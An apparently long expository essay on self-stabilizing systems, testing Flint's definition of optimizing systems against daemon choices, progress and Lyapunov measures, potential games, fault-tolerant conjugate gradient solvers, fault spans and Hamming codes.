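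*Introducing the Self-Stabilizing SLEEPING Model* (Johnen and Rabie, 2026) describes machines that save energy by sleeping and partly set their own schedule. In its colouring algorithm, a machine whose colour clashes with a neighbour's wakes every *p* rounds, where *p* is a prime number that no other machine uses. Two machines with intervals of 101 and 103 rounds, for example, wake together only once every 10,403 rounds. Each machine therefore gets to change colour while none of its neighbours does, within a limited number of attempts.

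A stronger assumption about the daemon can also save memory. In *Leader Election via Unique Sink Orientation*, Chalopin and Kokkou (2025) start with labels that let machines check a solution by looking only at their neighbourhoods. They convert any such scheme with finitely many possible labels into a self-stabilizing algorithm by adding one bit per machine, but the algorithm needs Gouda's strong form of fairness. An earlier general method works even under an unfair daemon, but its memory per machine grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

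### Average, fair or hostile choices

Johnen and Rabie define an algorithm as self-stabilizing "under" a particular scheduler. Flint's definition does not specify a scheduler or anything equivalent, so whether a system qualifies as an optimizing system can depend on how one reads "tendency". The table applies three readings to examples from this section and the previous one.

| System | Random choices | Fair choices | Any choices |
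|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's ring, one machine moving at a time | Converges | Converges | Converges |
| Iteration with 0.4 | Converges with probability 1 | Converges | May fail if one variable is never updated |
| Iteration with 0.6 | Converges with probability 1 | May diverge | May diverge |
| Two colour-switching machines, distributed daemon | Converges with probability 1 | May loop | May loop |

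Flint could reply that whatever chooses the next step belongs inside the system. He asks for physically closed systems, and in a closed deterministic system the complete state fixes the whole run. For the two colour-switching machines, a state would then include the scheduler as well as the two colours. From (0, 0), some scheduler states would lead to the machines having different colours from each other, and others to endless switching. Different runs would then come from different starting states, and one would still have to decide which scheduler states the basin must include.

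## Whether something must decrease on the way to the target

Flint's square-root program lowers (x² − 2)² at each step of every run that leads to a root. Dijkstra's ring also converges, although its rule doesn't include any quantity to lower. A progress measure is a quantity that falls along every run until it reaches the target. Computer scientists also call it a variant or a potential, and control theorists call it a Lyapunov function. Every finite system that is certain to reach its target has one, so finding one does not show that a system is optimizing.

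### A measure for one algorithm

A maximal independent set is a group of machines in a network, no two of them neighbours, such that every machine outside the group has a neighbour in it. Cone, Hedetniemi and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Comparisons of Self-stabilizing Algorithms for Maximal Independent Sets*, describe several self-stabilizing algorithms that find one. In the earliest, by Shukla, Rosenkrantz and Ravi, each machine holds 1 if it is in the group and 0 if it isn't. Under a central daemon, there are two kinds of move:

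- A machine holding 0 may change to 1 if no neighbour holds 1.
- A machine holding 1 may change to 0 if some neighbour holds 1.

When no machine can move, the machines holding 1 form a maximal independent set. The proof that every run reaches such a state uses a score for each machine, which is 0 if the machine holds 1 and no neighbour does, 1 if it holds 0, and 2 if it and a neighbour both hold 1. M is the total of these scores.

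When a machine joins the group, its score falls from 1 to 0. Its neighbours all hold 0, so their scores stay at 1. When a machine leaves, its score falls from 2 to 1, and its neighbours' scores stay the same or fall. M therefore falls by at least 1 with every move. For n machines, M starts at 2n or less and can't go below 0, so no run has more than 2n moves. Cone and colleagues give the same bound, and prove it for a close variant by showing that a machine that joins never moves again.

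The table follows five machines in a chain, all starting at 1. The last column gives the largest number of moves any daemon could still make.

| Machine that moves | State afterwards | M | Most moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 3 | 1 |
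| 3 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

A daemon that picked machine 2 and then machine 4 would have finished in two moves.

The proof depends on the daemon. If two neighbours that both hold 0 move together, both join and M rises from 2 to 4. They can then leave together and repeat the cycle forever. Turau's version for a distributed daemon adds a waiting state and uses the machines' identifiers to decide which of them joins.

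### Counting the moves that remain

The last column of the table suggests a measure that works for any algorithm. Suppose a system has finitely many states and every run reaches the target, whatever the daemon does. Let L(s) be the largest number of moves the daemon can make from state s before the run reaches the target.

This number is always finite. No run visits the same state twice before reaching the target, because otherwise the daemon could repeat the moves in between forever. A run therefore makes at most as many moves as there are states outside the target.

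L also falls with every move. If a move leads from a state s outside the target to a state t, the daemon could make that move and then follow the longest run from t. So L(s) is at least 1 + L(t).

Conversely, suppose some move is always possible outside the target, and every such move lowers a measure whose values are whole numbers of 0 or more. Then every run must reach the target. So a finite system has such a measure exactly when it is certain to converge. In Dijkstra's ring of four machines, the largest value of L is 13, the step bound from Apt and Shoja's formula. The number of privileges isn't a progress measure for the ring, because it can stay the same for several moves.

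The shortest possible number of moves to the target need not decrease with each move either. In the table's run, it is 2 in each of the first four states. The average can even rise. Suppose a state allows two moves, one that reaches the target at once and one that leads to a state with four forced moves left. The two possible runs take one and five moves, an average of 3, but after the first move of the longer run the average is 4. In *Efficient Heuristics and Machine Learning Approach for Fault Characterization*, Garu and Nguyen (2026) define the longest count and the average as the maximum and average "rank" of a state.

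The definition of L also has to suit the convergence guarantee. If a system converges only under a fair daemon, the number of moves may have no limit, in which case L is infinite. For weak stabilization, which guarantees only that some run succeeds, L should be the smallest number of moves to the target, because at least one available move always lowers it.

With random moves, a measure that falls on average can be enough. *Confluence and Convergence in Probabilistically Terminating Reduction Systems* (2017) uses one for a three-machine version of Herman's ring that also allows an even number of tokens. Each token adds 4 to the measure, plus 1, 2 or 4 depending on which machine holds it. With tokens at the first two machines, the measure is 11. After one step it is 0, 11, 13 or 14 with equal probability, so it can rise, but its average falls to 9.5. Bruna and colleagues also used a Lyapunov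 function for the larger ring, and derived their 4N²/27 bound on the average stabilization time from its maximum.

L is easy to define but often hard to compute. For example, ten machines that are all neighbours, each with ten possible colours, have ten billion states. Garu and Nguyen simplified this computation for a colouring algorithm in which a machine that clashes with a neighbour switches to a colour that no neighbour has. Each move removes at least one clash and creates none, so the number of clashes is a progress measure. The number of moves left depends only on which neighbours clash, not on their colours. For nine machines, this reduced 387 million states to 4,361 cases.

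Proofs of convergence often don't use L. *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016) describes "convergence stairs", a list of conditions, each stricter than the last, where every run that satisfies one condition eventually satisfies the next. The proof for Dijkstra's ring also worked in stages.

Every finite system that is certain to converge has an L. For a timer that counts down to zero, L is the time on the display, yet few people would call the timer an optimizer.

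### Continuous states

For a rule like x/2 + 1, the distance to the target can serve as the decreasing measure. The number of moves left can't, because in exact arithmetic the rule only approaches its target. Converse Lyapunov theorems show when a continuous system must have a decreasing measure. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) surveys these theorems.

For a differential equation with its target at the origin, a Lyapunov function is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, grows without limit far away, and decreases along every solution outside the origin. If such a function exists, the origin is uniformly globally asymptotically stable: solutions that start near the origin stay near it, all solutions approach it, and one bound on how fast they approach holds for all starting points at the same distance. In 1955 Kurzweil and Massera each proved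 the converse, that an infinitely differentiable Lyapunov function exists if the origin is stable in this sense and the right-hand side of the equation is continuous.

Massera's method resembles counting the moves left. It integrates some function of the solution's distance from the target over all future time. For the equation dx/dt = −x, a solution that starts at x is at xe⁻ᵗ after time t, and integrating its square gives V = x²/2. Kurzweil's version also covers equations with several solutions from the same starting point, by taking the largest integral over all of them, much as L takes the longest run over all the daemon's choices.

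For step-by-step rules, the theorem also requires stability to be robust, meaning that it survives small enough disturbances at every step. The permitted size of the disturbances may depend on the state, but may shrink to zero only at the target. The rule may allow several next states, provided that the set of options is nonempty, closed and bounded, and that a slight change in the current state never adds options far from the existing ones. A smooth Lyapunov function then exists exactly when stability is robust. Kellett reports that stability is always robust if the rule is continuous away from the target.

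*Computable Centering Methods for Spiraling Algorithms and their Duals* (2020) quotes Giladi and Rüffer's summary of such results: "in essence, asymptotic stability implies the existence of a Lyapunov function." These results hold only under certain conditions. For example, suppose a rule halves every rational number and sends every irrational x to some rational number between |x| and 2|x|. After one step the state is rational, and it then halves forever, so it converges to 0 from any starting point. But if tiny disturbances make the state irrational before each step, it grows at every step. The measure that equals |x| for rational numbers and 3|x| for irrational ones falls at every undisturbed step, but it is not continuous, and no continuous Lyapunov function exists for this rule.

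Kosoy called the perturbation clause in Flint's definition redundant. If the clause covers recurring disturbances, it isn't redundant for this rule, because the undisturbed rule converges from every real number.

### When the natural objective rises

An algorithm can have a progress measure even if the quantity its designer cares about sometimes rises. In the independent-set algorithm, a natural count of errors is the number of machines that can move. Suppose a hub has ten neighbours with no other links, and only the hub and one neighbour hold 1. Two machines can move. If the hub leaves the group, the other nine neighbours can all join, so the number of errors rises from 2 to 9, while the progress measure M falls from 13 to 10.

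Under Newton's rule for √2, the residual |x² − 2| can rise before it falls toward zero. From 0.1, the next estimate is 10.05, and the residual rises from 1.99 to about 99. It doesn't fall below 1.99 until the fourth step. Each step changes the residual from |x² − 2| to (x² − 2)²/(4x²), so the residual rises on the first step from any positive start below √0.4, about 0.63. From any estimate above √2, it falls by more than a factor of 4 at each step.

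The quantity |(x − √2)/(x + √2)| falls from 0.87 to 0.75 on the same first step. Each step squares it, so it falls from every positive start except √2. But calculating it requires √2, the number the program is meant to compute. Calculating the residual requires only the current estimate, so a program can use the residual to decide whether to accept a step.

Starting from 0.1, a line search that halves the step until the residual falls rejects 10.05, 5.08 and 2.59 and accepts 1.34, which is much closer to √2. But adding the line search changes the rule the program follows, and the new rule can get stuck, as it did on z³ − 2z + 2.

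### Machines as players

Game theory has a version of the same theorem, in which each machine is a player and each move is a change that raises that player's own payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can gain by changing alone. A game has the finite improvement property if every sequence of these moves ends, which can happen only at an equilibrium.

Apt and Shoja report a finding by Yen, Huang and Turau that self-stabilizing algorithms for maximal independent sets correspond to games with this property. One suitable payoff for the algorithm above is 0 for a machine outside the group, 1 for a machine in the group with no neighbour in it, and −1 for one in the group with a neighbour in it. Each legal move then raises the mover's payoff by 1, and the equilibria are exactly the maximal independent sets. Each machine's score in M is 1 minus its payoff, so M falls by the same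 amount as the players' total payoff rises.

Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that a finite game has the finite improvement property exactly when some function of the players' choices rises with every improving change. *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (2026) calls such a function a generalized ordinal potential. *The Buck-Passing Game* (2018) adds the equivalent condition that the graph of improving changes has no loops.

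The proof in *Coordination Games on Graphs* (2015) defines the potential of a state as the number of improvement sequences that end at that state. For two neighbours running the independent-set algorithm, only one sequence ends at (1, 1), the one that starts there. Three end at (1, 0), because a sequence can start there or arrive from (1, 1) or (0, 0).

The potential need not measure anything that the players want. Suppose two players each get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If they start from cooperation and defect one after the other, each gains by switching, but their total payoff falls from 6 to 5 to 2. The game still has a potential that rises at both steps.

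Dijkstra's ring corresponds to a game with no equilibrium. In Apt and Shoja's version, machine 0 gets a payoff of 1 if its number differs from its left neighbour's, and every other machine gets 1 if its number equals its left neighbour's. Some machine can always move, which means some player can always improve, so play never ends and no function can rise with every move. L still falls to 0 as the ring approaches its target, then stays there while exactly one player at a time can improve. The payoffs alone don't guarantee this convergence in larger rings, because they don't make machine 0 take the numbers in order.

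### Ranking states instead of choosing a target

Several commenters on Flint's essay wanted to replace the target set with a ranking of all states, such as a utility function, which scores every state. In the review quoted earlier, Kosoy objects that a target set only separates good states from bad ones, while utility functions allow any number of degrees. Another commenter asked how one could tell that a system was approaching its target without some way to compare states outside the target set. That commenter also gave the example of travelling as fast as possible, a goal with no final state.

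Flint agreed that a target set can't describe a system that moves in a direction without having a destination. But he objected that one can always find some ranking that a system's behaviour follows, so every system would count as optimizing. The commenter offered a counterexample: a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe, where nothing happens even if someone moves the rock. Flint accepted that a constant score fits the rock's behaviour but should not count. He became more open to rankings, provided that one could also measure how tightly a system's behaviour is constrained. Without that measure, he pointed out, a score based on entropy would make every physical system an optimizing system.

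The longest-run theorem partly supports Flint. For any finite system that is certain to converge, one can construct a ranking afterwards by placing states higher when they have fewer moves left. But his claim about every system is too strong if each change must improve the ranking. A finite system with a reversible rule always returns to its starting state, so no ranking can improve at every step. For such systems, the claim can hold only if the ranking allows ties or the description leaves out some details of the state.

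The theorem also gives a way to compare states outside the target, since the target and the rule together determine a ranking. However, this ranking measures time left, not success. The measure that decreases under Newton's rule ranks 10.05 ahead of 0.1, although 10.05 is a much worse approximation to √2, so it doesn't supply the degrees that Kosoy wanted.

The theorem doesn't apply to a goal without an endpoint, because it covers finite systems, which can't keep improving forever. A target set can still describe part of such a goal. If a rule adds 1 to a speed at every step, the speed eventually reaches at least 100 from any start, and the same is true for any other threshold. If someone reduces the speed along the way, the system still reaches the threshold, but later. The states at or above any given threshold therefore form a valid target set, although no state belongs to all of these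 sets.

Flint considered accepting only rankings with a compact representation, though he thought this looked "quite dicey". Results on Lyapunov functions support his doubt. The system

dx/dt = −x + xy

dy/dt = −y

converges to (0, 0) from everywhere, and log(1 + x²) + y² is a Lyapunov function for it. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) proves that no ratio of polynomials will do, extending an earlier result for polynomials. The difficulty is that x can grow enormously before it shrinks. From (1, 10) it climbs to about 810, while the Lyapunov function falls from about 100.7 to 14.4. A short formula therefore exists only if one allows logarithms or something similar.

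*Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) notes that polynomial systems that converge exponentially near the target have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions. Without exponential convergence, such a function may not exist even on a small region. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) gives a cubic system in two variables that converges to the target from every starting point but has no Lyapunov function that can be written as a power series around the target.

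Dovetail's definition doesn't require searching for a compact ranking, because the ranking is given in advance. Under this definition, Newton's rule for √2 fails if the ranking is by |x² − 2|, since its first step from 0.1 increases that value, but it succeeds from every positive start if the ranking is by |(x − √2)/(x + √2)|.

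## Solvers that remember more than their current estimate

Newton's rule for √2 recovers from an overwritten estimate because each step recalculates how far off the current estimate is. To save time, many solvers for large systems of equations store that information and update it instead of recalculating it. If someone overwrites the estimate mid-run, the stored information no longer matches it, and the solver can stop at a wrong answer while its own test indicates success.

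### Two methods for the same equations

The systems have the form Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b is a known list of numbers and x is the unknown list. The residual, r = b − Ax, measures how far an estimate is from satisfying the equations. Shewchuk (1994), in *An Introduction to the Conjugate Gradient Method*, explains two methods for symmetric, positive-definite matrices. "Positive-definite" means that x·Ax is positive for every x except zero, where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For such a matrix, the solution is the lowest point of

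f(x) = ½ x·Ax − b·x

and the residual points in the direction in which f falls fastest.

Steepest descent moves the estimate along the residual to the lowest point on that line. Each step computes

- r = b − Ax
- α = (r·r)/(r·Ar)
- new x = x + αr

The method of conjugate gradients stores three lists: the estimate x, the residual r and a search direction p. It starts with r = b − Ax and p = r, and each step then computes

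- q = Ap
- α = (r·r)/(p·q)
- new x = x + αp
- new r = r − αq
- β = (new r·new r)/(r·r)
- new p = new r + βp

The last two lines compute directions that don't undo the progress of earlier steps. In exact arithmetic, the method solves a system with n unknowns in at most n steps. It is much faster than steepest descent on difficult problems. If the largest eigenvalue of A is 10,000 times the smallest, Shewchuk's bounds for cutting the error by a factor of a million are about 69,000 steps for steepest descent and 725 for conjugate gradients.

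A small example shows what the extra memory does. Let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, and let b = (1, 2). The equations are x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ = 2, so the solution is (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), both methods have residual r = (1, 2) and step size α = 5/9, so they move to (5/9, 10/9), where the residual is (4/9, −2/9).

Conjugate gradients then computes β = 4/81 and p = (40/81, −10/81). The next α is 9/10, which takes the estimate to exactly (1, 1) and the stored residual to (0, 0). Steepest descent goes to (25/27, 25/27) instead, and every further pair of steps multiplies its error by 2/27.

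Suppose someone adds 3 to the first coordinate after the first step, so that the estimate is (32/9, 10/9). Steepest descent computes a new residual, (−23/9, −2/9), and its next two estimates are about (1.019, 0.891) and (1.009, 1.000). By chance, the second is closer to (1, 1) than the undisturbed run's estimate at the same step.

Conjugate gradients still has the old residual r and search direction p, so it makes the same move as before and ends at (4, 1). Its stored residual is then (0, 0), although the true residual at that point is (−3, 0).

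### Why the error stays

In the conjugate gradient updates, x appears only in the line that changes x, so the values of α, β, r and p don't depend on it after the start. If someone adds d to x partway through a run, the disturbed and undisturbed runs still add the same αp at every later step, and their values of x continue to differ by exactly d. This holds for any matrix of any size.

A fault in r has a similar effect. Let g be the difference between the true residual and the stored one, b − Ax − r. After a step it is

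b − A(x + αp) − (r − αAp) = b − Ax − r

so g never changes. It is zero at a proper start. If a fault makes it nonzero and r later reaches zero, then Ax = b − g, which means that the run has solved a different system. In the example g is (−3, 0), and the run has correctly solved x₁ = 4 and 2x₂ = 2.

Steepest descent can have the same weakness. As written above, it multiplies by A twice per step, for Ax and for Ar. Programmers usually avoid the first multiplication by updating the residual as r − αAr. Shewchuk warns that the residuals are then computed "without any feedback" from x, so accumulated rounding errors can make the estimate converge to a point near the solution rather than the solution itself. After the change in the example, the version that updates the residual this way approaches (4, 1).

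A test based on the stored residual can't detect the problem. In *The Detection and Correction of Silent Errors in Pipelined Krylov Subspace Methods*, Carson and Hercík (2024) flipped single bits in a version of conjugate gradients designed for parallel computers. They tried all 64 bits of each of 14 variables, at three points in the run and on nine matrices. A run passed as convergent if its stored residual became small enough within 1.5 times the usual number of steps. They expected every run with a flipped bit in x to pass, because x influences no other variable, and attributed the exceptions to numbers too large for the format. A run can therefore pass with a badly wrong answer.

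### Damage to the search direction

Changing p leaves g at zero, so the stored residual remains correct, but the run may still fail. Reversing the sign of p after the first step of the example makes the next estimates about (0.11, 1.22), (−0.79, 1.26) and (−2.40, 0.99), which move away from (1, 1).

This happens because the ratio (r·p)/(r·r) also stays the same from one step to the next. In a normal run it is 1. Each step lowers f by

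α(r·p − ½ r·r)

so a ratio below ½ makes f rise at every step. Reversing p in the example changes the ratio to −1. The run can't recover, because the solution is where f is lowest. Unlike the error in x, however, this failure is visible, since the stored residual grows.

The ratio also limits a common remedy for rounding errors. Shewchuk's program recomputes the residual as b − Ax every 50 steps but keeps the old search direction, which works when the correction is small. In the disturbed example, recomputing the residual at the second step would give the true value, (−3, 0), at (4, 1). But combining this with the old direction gives p = (15, −4.5) and a ratio of −5. The next estimates are about (4.51, 0.85) and (5.09, 0.65), which are further from the solution.

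Discarding the old direction and setting p = r avoids this. The program then behaves as if it had just started from the current estimate, and conjugate gradients converges from any starting estimate if r and p match that estimate.

| Method | Lists it carries forward | After 3 is added to x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest descent, residual recomputed | x | Approaches (1, 1) |
| Steepest descent, residual updated | x, r | Approaches (4, 1) |
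| Conjugate gradients | x, r, p | Stops at (4, 1) |
| Conjugate gradients, only r recomputed at step two | x, r, p | Moves away from (1, 1) |
| Conjugate gradients, restarted with p = r | x, r, p | Reaches (1, 1) in two more steps |

### A repair that doesn't need to find the fault

Sao and Vuduc (2013), in *Self-stabilizing iterative solvers*, applied Dijkstra's idea to this problem. They were concerned with soft faults, which are temporary hardware errors, such as a flipped bit, that don't crash the program and may go unnoticed. Their recipe has three steps:

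1. Treat the running solver as the system, and some or all of the variables it needs to continue as its state.
2. Find a condition that must hold at each iteration for the solver to converge. States that meet it are valid.
3. Add a mechanism that takes the solver from any invalid state to a valid one within a guaranteed number of iterations, without having to detect the fault.

A valid state can be far from the solution, so the solver recovers in two stages. It first returns to a valid state in finitely many iterations, then approaches the solution as an ordinary iterative method does. Only the first stage corresponds to Dijkstra's convergence to a legitimate state.

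For conjugate gradients, Sao and Vuduc replace an ordinary step with a repair step at regular intervals. Boston, Gong and Carbin (2018), in *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models*, write it out. The repair computes r = b − Ax and q = Ap, and then uses different formulas for the two coefficients:

- α = (r·p)/(p·q)
- β = −(new r·q)/(p·q)

The other updates are the same. In a run without faults, these formulas give the usual values of α and β. After a fault, the new α still minimizes f along p, even if p points the wrong way. The new residual is then perpendicular to the old direction, which returns the ratio (r·p)/(r·r) to 1 for the next step.

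In the example, suppose the repair comes immediately after someone changes the estimate to (32/9, 10/9). The true residual is (−23/9, −2/9) and p is still (40/81, −10/81), so α is −4.5. Because α is negative, the estimate moves backwards along p, to (4/3, 5/3). The new residual is (−1/3, −4/3), β is −0.6, and one ordinary step then reaches exactly (1, 1).

Larger systems may take longer to recover. After a fault, the repair makes the next search direction compatible with the previous one, but it can't restore the relation to all the earlier directions that guarantees a finish within n steps. Sao and Vuduc instead prove convergence in the limit, using the Zoutendijk condition. The condition holds if the squared residuals, each multiplied by the squared cosine of the angle between the search direction and the direction of steepest descent, have a finite sum. If it holds and the angles stay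 bounded away from 90 degrees, the residual must shrink to zero.

The proof requires repairs to be frequent enough for the type and rate of faults. A repair step needs two multiplications by A instead of the usual one. If these multiplications account for most of the computation, repairing every 10 steps adds about 10% and repairing every 50 steps about 2%, not counting any extra work to make the repair reliable. Less frequent repairs add less computation but let the solver waste more steps after a fault. The program also has to recompute the residual before it accepts an answer. Otherwise the disturbed run in the example would stop at (4, 1) after two steps, before a repair due at step 10.

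Sao and Vuduc assume that a small part of the computation, including the repair, runs reliably. They tested convergence and overhead under different types and rates of fault, and described how the amount of reliable computation needed depends on the fault rate and the problem being solved. Their solvers do check for faults, but the check can be as simple as looking for infinities and for "not a number", the value a computer gives for 0/0. The repair can't remove such values from x, because b − Ax would contain them too. The repair also produces 0/0 if a fault has set p to zero.

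### Checking the program as well as the mathematics

A proof about the method doesn't guarantee that a program carries out the repair correctly, or that the hardware fails in the way the proof assumes. Boston and colleagues built Leto, a system for checking the program. A developer describes the faults the hardware may produce, and Leto uses an automatic theorem prover to compare a run with those faults to a run without them.

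The check of the conjugate gradient program established two properties, assuming at most one arithmetic fault of limited size. First, the program can compute the repair correctly even on unreliable hardware, by calculating Ax and Ap twice and repeating the calculation until the two copies agree. Second, an error in an entry of q during an ordinary step stays smaller than the largest entry of A, as the repair method requires. The program had 167 lines and needed 22 handwritten annotations, and the check took about four seconds.

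Leto verified these conditions, but the theorem that they lead to convergence still depends on Sao and Vuduc's proof. The limit of one fault also matters. Boston and colleagues point out that in a simpler program that uses duplication, two faults could produce the same wrong value in both copies, and the comparison would miss them.

Some solvers, such as the Jacobi method, need no repair step. The Jacobi method solves each equation for one unknown, using the latest estimates of the others. It reads A and b again at every iteration and carries forward only x, so a fault that changes x just gives it a new starting point. Boston and colleagues call it "naturally self-stabilizing" as long as faults leave A unchanged. The number of extra iterations grows only with the logarithm of the error, as it did for the rule x/2 + 1.

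### Wrong labels in a graph

The same problem can affect computations that don't involve residuals. A connected component of a graph is a set of points that are linked to one another, directly or through other points, but not to the rest. Label propagation finds these components by giving each point a different number as its label. Each point then repeatedly takes the smallest label among its own and its neighbours'. Once the labels stop changing, two points have the same label if and only if they are in the same component.

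Suppose points 1 and 2 are linked, and so are 3 and 4. The labels settle at 1, 1, 3, 3. If a fault changes the last label to 9, point 4 copies the 3 from its neighbour and recovers. If the fault changes it to 1 instead, point 3 copies the 1, and the labels become 1, 1, 1, 1. The program now finds one component instead of two, and it can't recover because the rule never raises a label.

A 2016 algorithm by Sao, Green and colleagues checks the labels after each round. A label higher than the point's own number must be wrong, because labels start at that number and can only fall, so the algorithm recomputes it reliably. This check would catch the 9 but not the 1. When Boston and colleagues verified the algorithm, they allowed any number of faulty writes, but every faulty value in their model was large enough to fail the check.

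*Self-stabilizing Connected Components* (Sao, Engelmann and colleagues, 2019) analyses which combinations of labels are valid and presents procedures to detect and correct invalid ones. For a graph with V points, these procedures add computation at most proportional to V log V and storage proportional to V. The paper compares its algorithm with triple modular redundancy, which runs three copies of a computation and takes a majority vote. In tests with simulated faults, the self-stabilizing algorithm was more resilient in 80% of cases and needed fewer iterations in total.

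### Going back to a saved state

A program can recover from an error by returning to an earlier state instead of continuing from the damaged one. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (Fasi, Langou and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme by Chen that tests a solver every *d* iterations and saves a checkpoint after every *c* tests. The test recomputes the residual and checks that two vectors that should be perpendicular still are. If it finds an error, the program goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work from there.

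Returning to a checkpoint restores x, r and p together, so they match again. It also preserves the search directions' relation to earlier ones, which Sao and Vuduc's repair may lose. But the program has to test its state before saving it, because otherwise it can save a silent error in the checkpoint and later return to it.

Tremodeux, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-tolerant numerical iterative algorithms at scale*, combine protection against three kinds of error in one repeating schedule:

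- After a certain number of iterations, a test looks for arithmetic errors.
- After several such tests, checksums look for changes in memory, and the program saves its changing lists in memory.
- After several of these saves, the program writes everything, including A, to permanent storage in case a processor crashes.

They derive the schedule with the lowest expected time per iteration from the cost of each measure and the frequency of each kind of error. For crashes alone, they cite a classical formula by Young and Daly, which sets the time between checkpoints at

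√(2μC)

where μ is the average time between failures and C is the time needed to save a checkpoint. With one failure a day and one minute per checkpoint, this comes to about 54 minutes.

Tremodeux and colleagues applied their analysis to conjugate gradients and found that the best schedule greatly reduced the overhead in several scenarios. They calculated these results from formulas rather than measuring them on a large machine, and they assumed that the tests never miss an error or raise a false alarm, and that silent errors never occur during tests, saves or recoveries. They describe Sao and Vuduc's method as a completely different approach because it never returns to an earlier state, and note that it can affect the speed of convergence unpredictably.

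*Resiliency in Numerical Algorithm Design for Extreme Scale Simulations* (Agullo, Altenbernd and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of algorithms: those that detect errors, "error-aware" ones that correct errors something else has detected, and "error-oblivious" ones that absorb errors without detecting them. Jacobi's recovery from a changed x is error-oblivious. So is the core of Sao and Vuduc's repair, which runs on schedule whether or not a fault has occurred. In both cases recovery depends on A and b, while a program that returns to an earlier state also depends on an undamaged copy of that state.

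### The estimate is not the whole state

Varying the starting estimate of conjugate gradients does not test how the method responds to a disturbance in the middle of a run. At the start, the program calculates r and p from x, so the three lists always match. Overwriting x later produces a combination that no proper start could. Someone who varied only the starting estimate would conclude that the basin contains every x, but that basin does not describe recovery from a disturbance during the run.

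The argument that a transient fault just gives the system a new initial state therefore applies only if the state includes everything the program carries forward. In the two-variable example, x, r and p contain six numbers. The stored residual matches the estimate only if two equations hold, so the matching states form a four-dimensional set within a six-dimensional space. A random change to x, however small, takes the state out of this set with probability one. Newton's method for √2, by contrast, still converges to √2 after any change that leaves its estimate positive.

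Under Flint's definition, whether conjugate gradients is an optimizing system depends on the target and the permitted disturbances. It is not one if the target is the correct x and someone may overwrite x during a run. If the target is instead a stored residual r of zero, the method recovers from any change to x, because the change does not affect r. A simple stopping test measures this stored residual, so a person who judged the system by that test would find it perfectly robust to changes in x.

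The repair step changes the first verdict if the faults meet Sao and Vuduc's conditions. They point out that without faults, their version is equivalent to ordinary conjugate gradients, apart from rounding. As with the two rules for Dijkstra's ring, watching undisturbed runs would not show which version can recover.

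## Error correction and disturbances that never stop

Kosoy objects that the perturbation clause in Flint's definition is redundant. This holds for a single change that leaves the system in its basin, but the objection doesn't settle which changes leave it there, or whether they still do when repeated. It also has little bearing on faults that keep occurring for as long as the system runs, as they do in computer memory and very large computations.

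### How far faults can take a system

Arora and Gouda supplied a way to answer these questions in 1993. They treated a fault as one more action that changes the state, and asked how far faults and the program's own steps could take the system together. Arora and Kulkarni, in *Detectors and Correctors*, give the formal definition. Let S be a set of states from which the program works correctly, and let F be a class of faults. A set of states T is a fault span if

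- T contains S,
- no step of the program leads out of T, and
- no fault in F leads out of T.

If every state in T is also in the basin of attraction, the system recovers from any finite number of these faults, in any order.

Newton's rule for √2 can satisfy the perturbation clause for one class of faults and not for another, so the clause has to specify the class. If a fault halves the estimate, a positive estimate stays positive, and Newton's rule also keeps it positive, so the positive numbers form a fault span inside the basin of √2. If a fault instead subtracts 1, one subtraction from √2 gives 0.414, which still leads to √2, but a second in a row gives −0.586, which leads to −√2. Every fault span for this fault therefore includes negative numbers, which lie outside the basin.

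A fault span does not guarantee that the system gets close to its target while faults continue. If a fault halves the estimate after every Newton step, the estimate stays positive but settles at √(2/3), about 0.816. Arora and Kulkarni assume that each run contains only finitely many faults, because in general no program can guarantee progress if faults occur forever. If a program can make progress despite them, they suggest treating the recurring faults as part of the program. In the Newton example, the halving becomes part of the update rule, and 0.816 is the new rule's fixed point.

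Fault spans can be large. In *The Fault Span of Crash Failures*, Varghese and Jayaram study network protocols whose machines lose their memory when they crash and whose links are unreliable. Crashes can drive such a network into a state that combines machine states and messages from different runs, so no protocol of this kind can pass a token correctly. This gives designers a reason to aim for recovery from every state, as Dijkstra did.

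The length of a disturbance can matter too. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulate a server that can process 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. The client's software resends any request that goes unanswered for four steps. The server recovers from some surges in demand. But a surge that lasts long enough moves the system out of the basin. The repeated requests then keep the server overloaded after demand has returned to 30, and the backlog grows without limit. Processing original requests before repeated ones can prevent this.

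### Sixteen codewords

One can list exactly which disturbances an error-correcting code survives. The Hamming (7,4) code stores four bits of data in a seven-bit word and uses the other three bits for parity checks. The positions in the word are numbered from 1 to 7 in binary. Each check corresponds to one of the three binary places and covers the positions whose numbers have a 1 in that place. A check passes if an even number of the bits it covers are 1.

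If a single bit flips, the pattern of failed checks gives its position in binary. In an example from the University of New Brunswick's *Error Correction and the Hamming Code*, the pattern is 101, or 5, so the decoder flips bit 5 back.

Of the 128 possible words, 16 pass all three checks. These are the codewords, and any two of them differ in at least three positions. Each codeword has seven neighbours that differ from it in one position, and no two codewords share a neighbour. The codewords and their neighbours therefore make up all 16 × 8 = 128 words, so one step of decoding takes every possible word to a codeword.

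A Hamming decoder may produce the wrong codeword. Suppose the stored word is 0000000 and bits 1 and 2 flip, giving 1100000. The check results form the binary number 011, or 3, so the decoder flips bit 3, which was correct. The result, 1110000, is a codeword, so every check now passes and further decoding changes nothing. Any two flips lead to a wrong codeword, because the decoder always adds a third error.

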